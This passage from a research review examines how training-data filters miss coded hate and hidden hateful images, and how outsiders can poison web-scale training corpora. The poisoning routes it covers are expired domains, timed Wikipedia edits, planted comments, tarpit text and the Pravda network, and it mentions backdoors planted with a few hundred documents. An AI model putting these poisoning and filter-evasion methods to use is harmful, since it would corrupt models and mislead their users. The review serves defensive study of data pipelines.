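A more recent method, *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does not need to be given the hidden shape in advance. The person who generates such an image starts from a plain picture of the hidden shape. *ControlTrace* trained a small network on 9,600 pairs of finished scenes and their starting pictures to reconstruct the starting picture from the scene. A vision-language model is then used to identify what the reconstructed picture shows.

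They tested it on 6,000 new scenes that hid everyday shapes, real words or made-up words. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, identified 60.2% of the shapes with this method, 33.3% with the best earlier method and 6.3% from the unaltered scenes. Adaptive View Retrieval has no library of everyday shapes, so Liu and colleagues tested a variant in which the model answered a question about each of the seven views and the most common response was taken as its answer. This variant identified 19.4% of the shapes.

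In 45.1% of the scenes, at least one of the seven answers was right. The gap between 45.1% and 19.4% is relevant to an earlier result from Chen and Soydaner. They report that questioning a model about several views succeeded on 98.2% of a different set of 112 images, but they counted an image as solved if any view led to a correct answer. A filter doesn't have the correct answers, so it would need a way to choose among the views.

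The new method's network was trained on images made with one generator and one add-on, and it did badly on images made with some others. With one different add-on, it identified only 4.8% of the shapes, while the best earlier method identified 22.6%. New image generators could therefore make the method out of date even if the symbols stayed the same. The method would also return only a shape, so if no public source had described a symbol, the vision-language model might describe its lines correctly without connecting them to hate.

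### Newer models and training data

None of these experiments shows how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2, which several generations of models have since replaced. Liu and colleagues published in September 2026 but used open models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well recognise more hidden shapes unaided, and some can crop or transform an image before they answer. The 10.2% is best read as a result for the tools of early 2025.

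The experiments also tested moderation tools, not training-data pipelines. The closest link between the two is Q16, which LAION's developers and others have used to look for unsafe images in the LAION datasets. Its results suggest that such a check would find most openly shown symbols but miss about three quarters of the hidden ones. None of these studies ran a full pipeline on a dataset containing known hateful illusions and counted how many remained, or measured how common such images are on the web. If hateful illusions are very rare, openly shown symbols and hateful captions probably account for far more of the hateful content that enters the training data.

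A large developer could afford the computing for a more thorough check. Liu and colleagues' whole procedure took about 0.15 seconds per image on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020. At that speed, a billion images would take roughly 41,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on 1,000 chips. The developer would still have to decide which of the recovered shapes are hateful.

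## Whether a filter can keep up with new codes

On the pessimistic view, training-data filters will always miss some posts that use new codes, because people keep inventing codes and a filter can't recognise one until somebody has added it to a list, a set of labelled examples or a prompt.

A training-data filter runs long after people wrote the posts, so the developer can apply today's knowledge of codes to all of them. How much this helps depends on how long codes stay in use, how long they take to reach the list of known codes, and how old the developer's copy of that list is.

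### A worked example of listing lag

This example uses assumed numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Coded posts and new codes each appear at a steady rate. People use each code equally often every month for 24 months, and it enters the filter's list 12 months after its first use. The filter removes every post that contains a listed code. The training data covers the past five years.

A site that checks posts as they appear misses half of the coded ones. The codes in use on any given day are spread evenly between 0 and 24 months old, and those younger than 12 months aren't on the list yet.

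Now suppose a developer applies today's list to all five years. Take a post from $t$ months ago. Its code was between 0 and 24 months old at the time and is $t$ months older now. The filter misses the post only if the code is still younger than 12 months today, which means that it was younger than $12 - t$ months when the post appeared. The chance of a miss is therefore

$$m(t) = \frac{12 - t}{24} \quad \text{for } t < 12, \qquad m(t) = 0 \quad \text{for } t \ge 12$$

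The share of misses falls from 50% for today's posts to zero for year-old posts, so it averages 25% over the last year. That year makes up a fifth of the data and the other four years have no misses, so the overall share is 5%.

A developer who last updated the list two years ago does much worse. The list includes only codes that are now at least 36 months old. Every code in the last 12 months of posts is younger than that, so the filter misses all of those posts. For posts between 12 and 36 months old, the share it misses falls steadily with age from 100% to zero and averages 50%. In total, the filter misses 12 months' worth of posts plus half of another 24 months' worth, which is 24 months out of 60, or 40%.

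| Filter | Missed in the five-year data | Missed in the last year's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation at posting | 50% | 50% |
| Current list | 5% | 25% |
| List from one year ago | 20% | 75% |
| List from two years ago | 40% | 100% |

In this example, updating an old list matters more than listing codes sooner. If codes reached the list after three months instead of 12, the two-year-old list would still miss 25% of the coded posts, while a current list would miss only about 0.3%. A developer could also leave the last 12 months of text out of the training data. The current list in the original example, with its 12-month delay, would then miss nothing, but the model would learn nothing about the past year.

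Use of real codes rises and falls, rather than staying even for two years as in the example. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tracked hateful hashtags on Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It describes waves that built up, peaked and declined with the news. Anti-Asian hashtags peaked in February and March 2020, and hashtags mocking older people peaked about a month later. If every code lasted only three months and still took 12 months to reach the list, moderation at posting would miss every coded post, while filtering the five-year data with a current list would miss 17.5% of them. Other differences from the example help the filter. ADL listed some symbols long after their first use but within months of their wider use, and a code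 used mostly late in its life leaves fewer posts for the filter to miss.

The filter misses any code that is never added to its list, no matter how late it runs. If a fifth of coded posts used such codes, the current list would miss 24% of coded posts instead of 5%.

The advantage of hindsight also ends when training starts. If a code is added to the list a month later, the developer can remove posts that use it from the stored data before training the next model. But the existing model has already learned from those posts, and filtering the data again will not change that model.

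### When hindsight misleads

A code's current meaning may not apply to older text. Extremists adopted the fire extinguisher emoji in late 2023, so a filter that applied the hateful meaning to posts from 2019 would remove only harmless ones. The filter therefore needs a start date for each code on its list and the date each document was written. A crawler records only when it saved a page, which may be years after someone wrote the text.

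*HALTT* warns that large models are prone to the same error, and tend to treat words that are offensive today as though they had always been offensive. Its team tried to limit this by giving the model only each word's dictionary definitions, without the word itself. The model then judged whether the definitions included at least one that was offensive and at least one that was not.

The resulting lexicon separates harmless senses from derogatory ones, which is what a filter with hindsight needs. But the team started with 21,263 entries from existing lists and ended with 19 words. To qualify, a word needed at least four letters, a detailed entry in the online dictionary Wiktionary, and at least four appearances in a collection of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964. Those rules suit the team's study of old words with newer hateful senses, but they exclude the number 88 and almost any recent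 coinage, including "goyslop".

### Searching for unlisted codes

Several research groups have tried to find codes automatically, which could shorten the lag and catch some codes that would otherwise never reach a list. *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* (2024), by Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues at American University, describes a search for new antisemitic phrases in posts that contained known ones. The researchers started with 16 known expressions, such as "New World Order", and collected 659 posts containing them from lightly moderated platforms. Software listed the two- and three-word phrases in the posts, kept those that were distinctive of particular posts, and took the 200 most frequent. It then dropped duplicates, the starting expressions, and phrases with openly Jewish terms, since those aren't coded, which left 94 phrases.

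The researchers then estimated which of the 94 phrases were antisemitic. They further trained the language model BERT on another 56,000 posts and used it to convert each phrase and the words around it into a list of numbers. They considered a phrase suspicious if its numbers were closer to those of the known expressions than the median phrase's numbers were. They repeated the comparison with ten different amounts of context and flagged the phrases that were suspicious in nine of the ten.

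They also checked the phrases against published glossaries and web searches, and judged 29 of them antisemitic. The method found 83% of these, and 63% of its flags were correct, or about 24 correct phrases and 14 wrong ones. It correctly flagged phrases such as "white genocide" and "FEMA camps" (a conspiracy theory about detention camps run by the US emergency management agency), but wrongly flagged others such as "big part" and "New York City".

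A person could sort through 38 phrases in an hour, but a filter that automatically added them all to its list would remove every page that mentions New York City. A follow-up by Wu, Kikkisetti and two colleagues takes account of this by presenting the method as a way to suggest terms for people to evaluate. It appeared in Digital Hate Review, a journal that published its first issue in September 2026.

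Some of the 29 phrases, including "white genocide", were already in glossaries and were new only to the software. So the test is good evidence that the method can rediscover codes, but weaker evidence that it can find them early. The method also can't find single words, because the researchers had no effective way to sort the useful ones from the rest. It searches only posts that contain a known expression, so it would miss a group that used none of the starting vocabulary.

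Kikkisetti and colleagues also report that a classifier works much better when it uses known codes, but their figures conflict. They combined a classifier for whole sentences with one for coded terms alone, and flagged a post if either classifier flagged it. On 132 test posts, the published rates imply about 34 false alarms for the coded-term classifier and only about eight for the combination. The combination flags every post that the coded-term classifier flags, so it can't produce fewer false alarms, and at least one of these results must be wrong.

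Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, searched for single words. They merged six public lists of hateful and abusive words and removed duplicates and words with mostly harmless uses, which left 749. One list included "India" as a slur. If they had kept it, the software would have suggested the names of other countries.

They then used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar contexts close together. Software picked out words whose cosine similarity to a listed word was at least 0.75, on a scale where 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. People checked every suggestion and rejected 36%. The longest updated word list had 1,433 words, compared with 749 in the original. On tweets from 2016 and 2017, one standard classifier was right 79% of the time with the original list and 85% with the longest one. The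 share of hateful tweets it found rose from 74% to 93%.

Ali and colleagues also tested an older classifier that had been right 90% of the time on its own data. It was right only 76% of the time on the 2016 and 2017 tweets. They take this as a sign that language had changed, but the change of dataset probably explains most of the fall. The older classifier comes from a 2017 paper, so language had hardly any time to change. A different team had collected and labelled the new tweets, and Ali and colleagues merged that team's "hateful" and "abusive" labels into one.

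The final system, which combined the updated list with BERT-type models, produced results similar to those of an existing commercial moderation service on newer posts. Out of 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022, the system flagged 663 and the service flagged 678, with 598 in common. Some of the tweets that only the new system flagged contained recent vocabulary, but one of them was "typical sigma behavior", which does not seem to be hate speech. The new system missed an insult containing "xenophobes" and "halfwits" because neither word was on its list.

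Ali and colleagues argue that word embeddings would also expose campaigns like the one on 4chan that used "Google" as a slur, because the word would appear where slurs usually do. They don't test this. A method that gives each word a single list of numbers combines all the word's uses, and nearly everyone who writes "Google" means the company. So such a method should work better on a forum where the hateful sense is common than on a general web crawl.

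The software de Kock and colleagues used to find forum slang relies on who uses a word and when, so it can work without a list of known terms, but a person still has to choose the forum.

### Adding new terms to a prompt

Once someone has found a new term, adding it to a prompt is much quicker than retraining a classifier. Vishwamitra and colleagues built a system that does this with GPT-4. At the start of a wave of hate, moderators supply 10 to 20 relevant tweets. Software extracts the key terms, checks a dictionary database to see whether they are new, and inserts the new insults and targets into a series of questions. GPT-4 is used to check whether a post mentions a target, whether it contains derogatory words, whether those words are aimed at the target and whether they incite hatred. It then classifies the post, and the posts it flags supply more terms. From ten tweets about face masks,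 the software found three terms, including "maskhole", and the list had grown to 39 by the end of the wave's build-up.

The researchers tested the system on 4,000 labelled tweets, 1,647 of them hateful. It was about 94% accurate in every quarter. Four existing moderation tools found only 15% to 31% of the hateful tweets. A BERT classifier that the researchers retrained after each quarter found 34% of them in the first quarter and 80% in the fourth, when it had months of examples to learn from.

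It is unclear how much the new terms contributed. With a general prompt, without the questions or the new terms, GPT-4 found 80% to 96% of the hateful tweets, depending on the topic. Its main weakness was false alarms. Between 69% and 82% of the tweets it flagged were hateful, compared with 92% to 96% for the full system. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its training data probably included plenty of text about the pandemic and the insults that arose from it.

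The test was also easier than a test of coded hate would be. "Maskhole" is obviously an insult, and the researchers did not assume that posters were trying to evade moderation. The dictionary check would probably miss an ordinary word with a new hateful sense, since the word is already in the dictionary.

All these methods start from hate that someone has already recognised, whether known expressions, a suspect forum or a handful of tweets. A developer preparing training data has more time to use these methods than a platform does, and can search the stored text, have people check the suggestions, and filter again before training begins.

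### Large models as readers

A large model could read every page and judge its meaning without a list of terms, which would help with hate that contains no telling words. In *Decoding Implicit Hate Speech*, Becker and Troschke (2023) describe an analysis of newspaper comments in which only one of 304 comparisons between Israel and Nazi Germany was explicit. In a separate set of about 1,200 comments on stories about the financier George Soros, their project found antisemitic statements in roughly 15%. A search for relevant words had found only a small fraction of these statements.

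According to Becker and Troschke, a person needs knowledge of the language, the context and the world to decode such comments. Large models are strongest on language, and the three that Firoozfar and colleagues tested did better when the prompt described how people form codes. The researchers' classification scheme gave better results than four older ones with all three models. Such a prompt doesn't need to name any codes, so it should go out of date more slowly than a list. However, GPT-5.4 still often missed familiar words with new meanings.

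The model's knowledge of the world is a weaker point, because it stops where the training data stops. Suppose this data ends a year before the filter runs, and the model learns a code only once someone has documented it. If the model relied on this knowledge alone, it would do no better than the one-year-old list in the worked example, which misses 20% of coded posts. A model can do better than a list by working out an unfamiliar code from the rest of the page, and the developer can add newer codes to the prompt.

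The context may be lost before the text reaches the model. A crawler may save only one page of a long thread, and text extraction discards the pictures that people are commenting on. *Evasive offenses* (Baden, 2023) gives the example of a comment from the day of the Christchurch mosque attacks: "What a great day, hopefully also soon here." Without the date or the surrounding discussion, any reader would take the comment as harmless, and so would a more capable model.

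Filtering all the text with a language model also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, while training takes about six. A filter model as large as the model being trained would therefore add about a third to the training computation if it processed the same text once. In practice it would have to process more, because developers discard much of the text after filtering. With three times as much text, filtering would take as much computation as training. A filter model one twenty-fifth the size would reduce this to 4% of the training computation, but smaller models generally retain less information about obscure codes.

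*HALTT* faced a similar choice on a much smaller scale. It judged open models too slow to reason at length about the history of a few thousand words, and used a model with 4 billion parameters for a simpler task. A large developer has far more computing power, but published research offers little help in estimating the cost. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies on detecting hate speech and found that only 44.6% reported any information about computing costs, according to *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026).

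False alarms would be another problem. If one web page in 1,000 were hateful and the GPT-4 system had the same error rates on web pages as on tweets, only about one in 45 of the pages it flagged would be hateful. The real share would probably be higher, because the test tweets all came from heated arguments and most web pages are easier to judge.

A developer could save money by having the large model look for codes in only a sample of the documents. The Olmo team had 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication. A random 1% sample would contain 97 million, and a code that appears in one document per million would be in about 97 of them. The model could suggest the code, a person could check it, and an ordinary text search could then find other uses for a smaller model to judge.

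### Baden's case against going further

Baden doubts that better filters are worth pursuing much further. In his account, each advance in filtering pushed hateful language into forms that are harder to classify. People respelled words to get past word lists, and once software could handle respellings, they turned to ordinary words with a second meaning. The hateful language that remains relies on recent events, other texts or who is talking to whom. A filter could in principle take these into account, but it would need ever more reference material, some of it personal, and more material leads to more chance matches.

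Some sentences also have no single correct reading. "Someday my friends and I will come visit" could be a friendly announcement or a threat. Baden concludes that any further gains will be limited and uncertain, and that trying to catch ambiguous language may do more harm than good.

His practical objection, that people would have to find and label the reference texts that explain each allusion, is weaker now. Large models learn much of this knowledge from ordinary training text and can work out many unfamiliar terms from a few examples, as Llama 3.3 did with Incels slang. Researchers also haven't studied this enough to know where the limit is. In the review that Vergani summarises, only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate, and only six combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge, all from 2024 or 2025.

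People who use codes also have less reason to change them in response to a training-data filter, since few of them ever notice it. Baden's worries about free speech and public backlash also apply less, since the filter leaves the post online. Becker and Troschke recommend choosing the more likely meaning when a comment is ambiguous, so that researchers don't label harmless comments antisemitic. A developer could reasonably drop any page with a plausible hateful reading, even when a harmless reading is more likely.

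That policy could remove a lot of text. Baden and Tzlil Sharon studied online references to conspiracy theories and found that fewer than one in ten were entirely unambiguous. Many of the rest also had a harmless reading, so a filter that dropped every doubtful page would also remove innocent ones.

Baden is right that no model can find the correct label for a sentence that doesn't have one. This may matter less for training data than for platforms, because a single ambiguous sentence gives a model little to learn from. Repetition is a harder problem. Suppose 10,000 posts pair the same innocent-looking phrase with the same ethnic group. A filter that judges one page at a time could reasonably keep them all, and a model trained on them may still learn the association. A search across the whole collection, like the one at American University, has a better chance of finding the phrase.

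## How deliberately placed text reaches a training corpus

Data poisoning differs from leakage in the intent of whoever published the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for state media articles and found that they made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data. State media presumably write mostly for human readers, in which case the articles leaked into the dataset. If a government had published the same articles to change how language models describe it, that would be poisoning.

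A filter has to treat both cases alike, but a poisoner can choose the pages and the timing, and can retry after a failure.

To poison a model, an attacker must be able to add text to pages that a crawler will copy. Enough copies of that text must then survive the developer's filtering, and the model must learn the intended behaviour from them. Researchers have measured access and survival for several routes into the corpus without training a model.

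### Expired addresses and timed edits

Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data and examined the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated two ways an outsider could get material into the data.

Some image datasets list web addresses instead of storing the images. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with captions, and developers who use it download the pictures themselves. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset.

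To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They answered every request with "not found", but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To see whether someone had already used this method, they checked two datasets for altered images on domains that had changed hands, and found no malicious case. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

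Buying an address also gets around any filter the dataset's maintainers ran when they collected the images. LAION's safety score describes the picture that was at the address at that time. A hateful picture that replaced it later would keep the old score and caption, and a developer could catch it only by filtering again after downloading.

The other method uses Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so dataset builders rely on its official snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia made twice a month. Software copies the articles in a predictable order, so an outsider can estimate when it will reach a given article. A false edit that is live at that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, used public edit histories to estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia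 would reach the snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Account bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker from poisoning that large a share of the articles.

Both methods have fairly simple defences. For image lists, the maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The downloading software then discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

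Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who enforced the hashes would therefore lose more than half of the images still available, even though most of those had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

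For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order over a full day, which they estimate would protect about 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit. That figure assumes the attacker doesn't restore the edit after someone reverts it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day. By then, editors would have reverted about 90% of the malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The paper reports that Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but not that Wikipedia adopted either defence.

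Neither approach works well for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only material that appears on many websites, though an attacker could post the material on more websites.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most training text comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let strangers add text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and four colleagues, estimates the inclusion probability of a comment, which is the chance that a piece of placed text ends up in the final training data. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

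$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. The software that extracts readable text kept 71.9% of these pairs. Finally, they ran the pages through the Olmo pipeline's filters, and 5.5% passed.

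The table follows one million crawled pages through these steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Placed comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules about form | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall probability is about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The researchers point out that this exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in the Olmo team's dataset. But reaching 0.13% would mean commenting on every page that has comments, so a realistic campaign would achieve less.

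If a poisoner wants $n$ documents in the final data and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts is $n/p$. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as the target, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in another team's experiments:

$$\frac{n}{p} = \frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages targeted in these attempts would have any comments, so someone would have to place far fewer comments than the headline figure.

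But a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the number of attempts would rise to roughly 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would also stop some comments, and the crawler would have to copy the page after the comment appeared. The researchers didn't measure these losses because they placed no comments on real websites. They did confirm on their own test site that automated posting works and that the comment survives extraction.

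The wording of the comment made little difference to whether it survived filtering. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed, but survival did not significantly improve. This is probably because these filters accept or reject whole pages, and a 37-word comment seldom changes the outcome for a long article.

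Online advertisements also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text from an advertiser in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. In 92.9% of the slots, the saved page contained only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. Opening 10,000 of the pages in a real browser didn't help, because most advertisements loaded in separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's text.

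These estimates are for one openly documented pipeline, and a company with other filters could get very different results. The planted comments in the main estimate favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and none were hateful. The filters the paper describes don't include a hate classifier either, so developers can't use the 5.5% to estimate how many hateful comments would survive a pipeline with one.

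### Separating comments from pages

Graf and colleagues suggest three defences for developers. The extraction software could remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also use software to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag new comments, such as a burst of them under a ten-year-old article.

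Treating comments separately would probably also reduce leakage, since a lot of coded hate appears in them. If a hate classifier scored each comment by itself, the surrounding article would not dilute the score, but the classifier would lose context that can reveal a code. Scoring each comment together with the text around it, then removing only the comments the classifier flags, might work better. Removing all comments would delete nearly everything on a forum.

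Comparing crawls requires an earlier copy of the page, which many pages won't have. It would also flag people who join a discussion late for innocent reasons. Website owners could do more to keep planted text from being posted by requiring accounts or limiting how quickly people can post. About 85% of the pages with comment systems run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

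### Poison that its makers advertise

Some people openly publish text meant to harm AI training. Poison Fountain is a service that generates subtly wrong text and code, which website owners can serve to AI crawlers. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* checked eight addresses that people on Reddit had disclosed as sources of such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them, all run by the tools' developers. It stored nothing usable from the other five, for mundane reasons such as rate limits and pages that only a browser can assemble.

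The researchers then searched two of FineWeb's 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents in all, for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured. They found one, which confirms that such text can reach a released dataset, though a single page of gibberish poses little threat to a model.

The share of Poison Fountain's prose that survived filtering varied widely by pipeline. It was 0.1% in one public pipeline, 13.0% in another and 50.8% in a third. A standard pipeline for code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code files, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from real projects, even though about two thirds of the code files that the researchers checked contained errors. That test assumes someone uploads the code to a public repository, where such pipelines get their data.

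In a further experiment, the researchers filled pages with machine-generated nonsense, and 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut this to 16.4%. The filters checked whether the text looked like ordinary writing, not whether it was true or made sense.

### What changing codes add

Changing hate codes are irrelevant to most kinds of data poisoning. They can help only someone who wants to plant content that a hate filter would otherwise catch. A false claim about a car or a faulty line of software contains nothing that such a filter would remove, and existing pipelines don't check facts.

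Suppose a developer adds a hate filter to the pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied, and it removes a share $h$ of the pages with a given kind of poison. The number of attempts becomes

$$\frac{n}{p\,(1-h)}$$

If the filter removes 90% of pages with open hate, the poisoner needs about 1.9 million attempts to place 250 documents. If it removes only 40% of pages with coded hate, the poisoner needs a little over 300,000. With harmless-looking text, 190,000 are enough. These removal rates are invented, because none of these studies tested hateful text, but they illustrate the limited benefit of a code. Coded hate can get past the filter more often than open hate, but not more often than harmless-looking text.

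Even a poisoner with a hateful aim may not need hate codes. A false accusation against an ethnic group can get past many toxicity classifiers if it is written politely and in ordinary words. The accusation against the journalist in the 2015 forum post probably would too.

Unlike other people who use hate codes, poisoners don't need human readers, so they can invent a code that no community uses and no database will list. They can also test their text against any filter that a developer has published. The failed attempt to improve comments with GPT-4.1 suggests that such testing achieves little against filters that assess form. It might achieve much more against a hate classifier, whose output depends on the wording.

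A model can learn what an invented code means only if the code appears near something that identifies its target. But text that makes this connection is easier to find than text that uses the code alone, whether by a filter or by a search of the whole collection.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can destroy codes. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on pages containing several kinds of poisoned text. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten pages. In another test, an unusual string of letters meant to trigger unsafe answers survived in only 6.7%, although the unsafe content itself survived in 70.0%. An invented spelling would probably survive about as rarely as the trigger. An ordinary word with a hidden meaning might survive more often, because it already fits in clean prose.

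### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through the open web comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, and uses no codes. According to ISD, the network has published more than 5.8 million articles through 87 sites. It mostly republishes posts from Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media.

The case for intent is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that the sites produced about three million articles a year but attracted almost no real visitors or followers, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. The group concluded that the network's main purpose was to get propaganda into AI systems, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives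 could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people close to the Russian government had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it. The sites may also have simply failed to attract readers, or their operators may receive funding for producing large numbers of articles, whether or not anyone reads them.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from a Moscow-based news network in about 33% of their answers (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots debunked the claims in another 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

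Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit because not all its prompts were published and because it used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Their own test of four chatbots with 13 prompts produced 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

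Nearly all those citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, topics for which a search returns little except poor sources. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would also appear in answers to broader questions.

The explanation is plausible for what Alyukov and colleagues observed, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots might well choose topics that nobody else covers, and the researchers accept that people may create some data voids on purpose. Their test was also small and used only English prompts.

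The latest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), was much larger. It analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, and was produced for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. It found that 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most of the others were to media and institutions that openly belong to the Russian state.

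The share of such answers did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants search for sources in each language. Their results also fit the data-void explanation poorly, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Both studies suggest, though, that the Pravda network itself has a small influence on the answers people normally receive.

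These audits measured chatbots that search the web when they answer. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article has usually just found it in a search, so the citation is not evidence that the article was in the training data. The chatbot's developer can also block the site the same day.

The most direct evidence for training data is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Common Crawl's archive had 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by providing a full directory of its pages. Links from other sites may also help. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* counted more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language versions of Wikipedia.

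The network therefore has access, but whether its pages survive filtering is unknown. Earlier operations had mixed results. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

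A Chinese operation called Glassbridge got only some of its text into the archive. Its sites load their articles through scripts, so Common Crawl saved those pages without the text, as it did with the advertisements. But the press releases on the same sites load without scripts, so it saved them in full. Llama completed one press release, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, almost word for word. The Pravda network can't yet be tested this way, because it published most of its articles after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

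### Blocking by source

The Pravda sites are publicly known, so a developer can exclude them with a source blocklist without judging each article. Requiring a claim to appear on several websites would be a much weaker filter, because the network publishes the same material on dozens of sites. The blocklist still needs updating, since the network has launched new domains around elections.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Latvian developer used this method for a model covering 34 European languages. The team excluded sites on blocklists of known propaganda outlets but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

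A test on search results helps explain why the blocklists were not enough. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages, because many were on mainstream sites. Using language models to classify pages by their content helped, but the best model had an F1 score of only 0.73, and smaller models often misclassified pages that only discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

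Removing whole topics avoids that difficult judgement but also removes accurate reporting. In the Latvian case, the filter would have discarded the propaganda along with independent Russian journalism about the war and ordinary writing by LGBT people.

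## What poisoned or leaked content does to a model

A page that gets past the filters is one of billions, and most pages have no measurable effect on the model. Harmful pages can matter in three ways. They can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves badly when a particular trigger appears and normally otherwise. They can shift an association, so that the model connects a group or a claim with something bad, however the prompt is worded. Or they can teach the model a code, which it can then recognise, explain or repeat.

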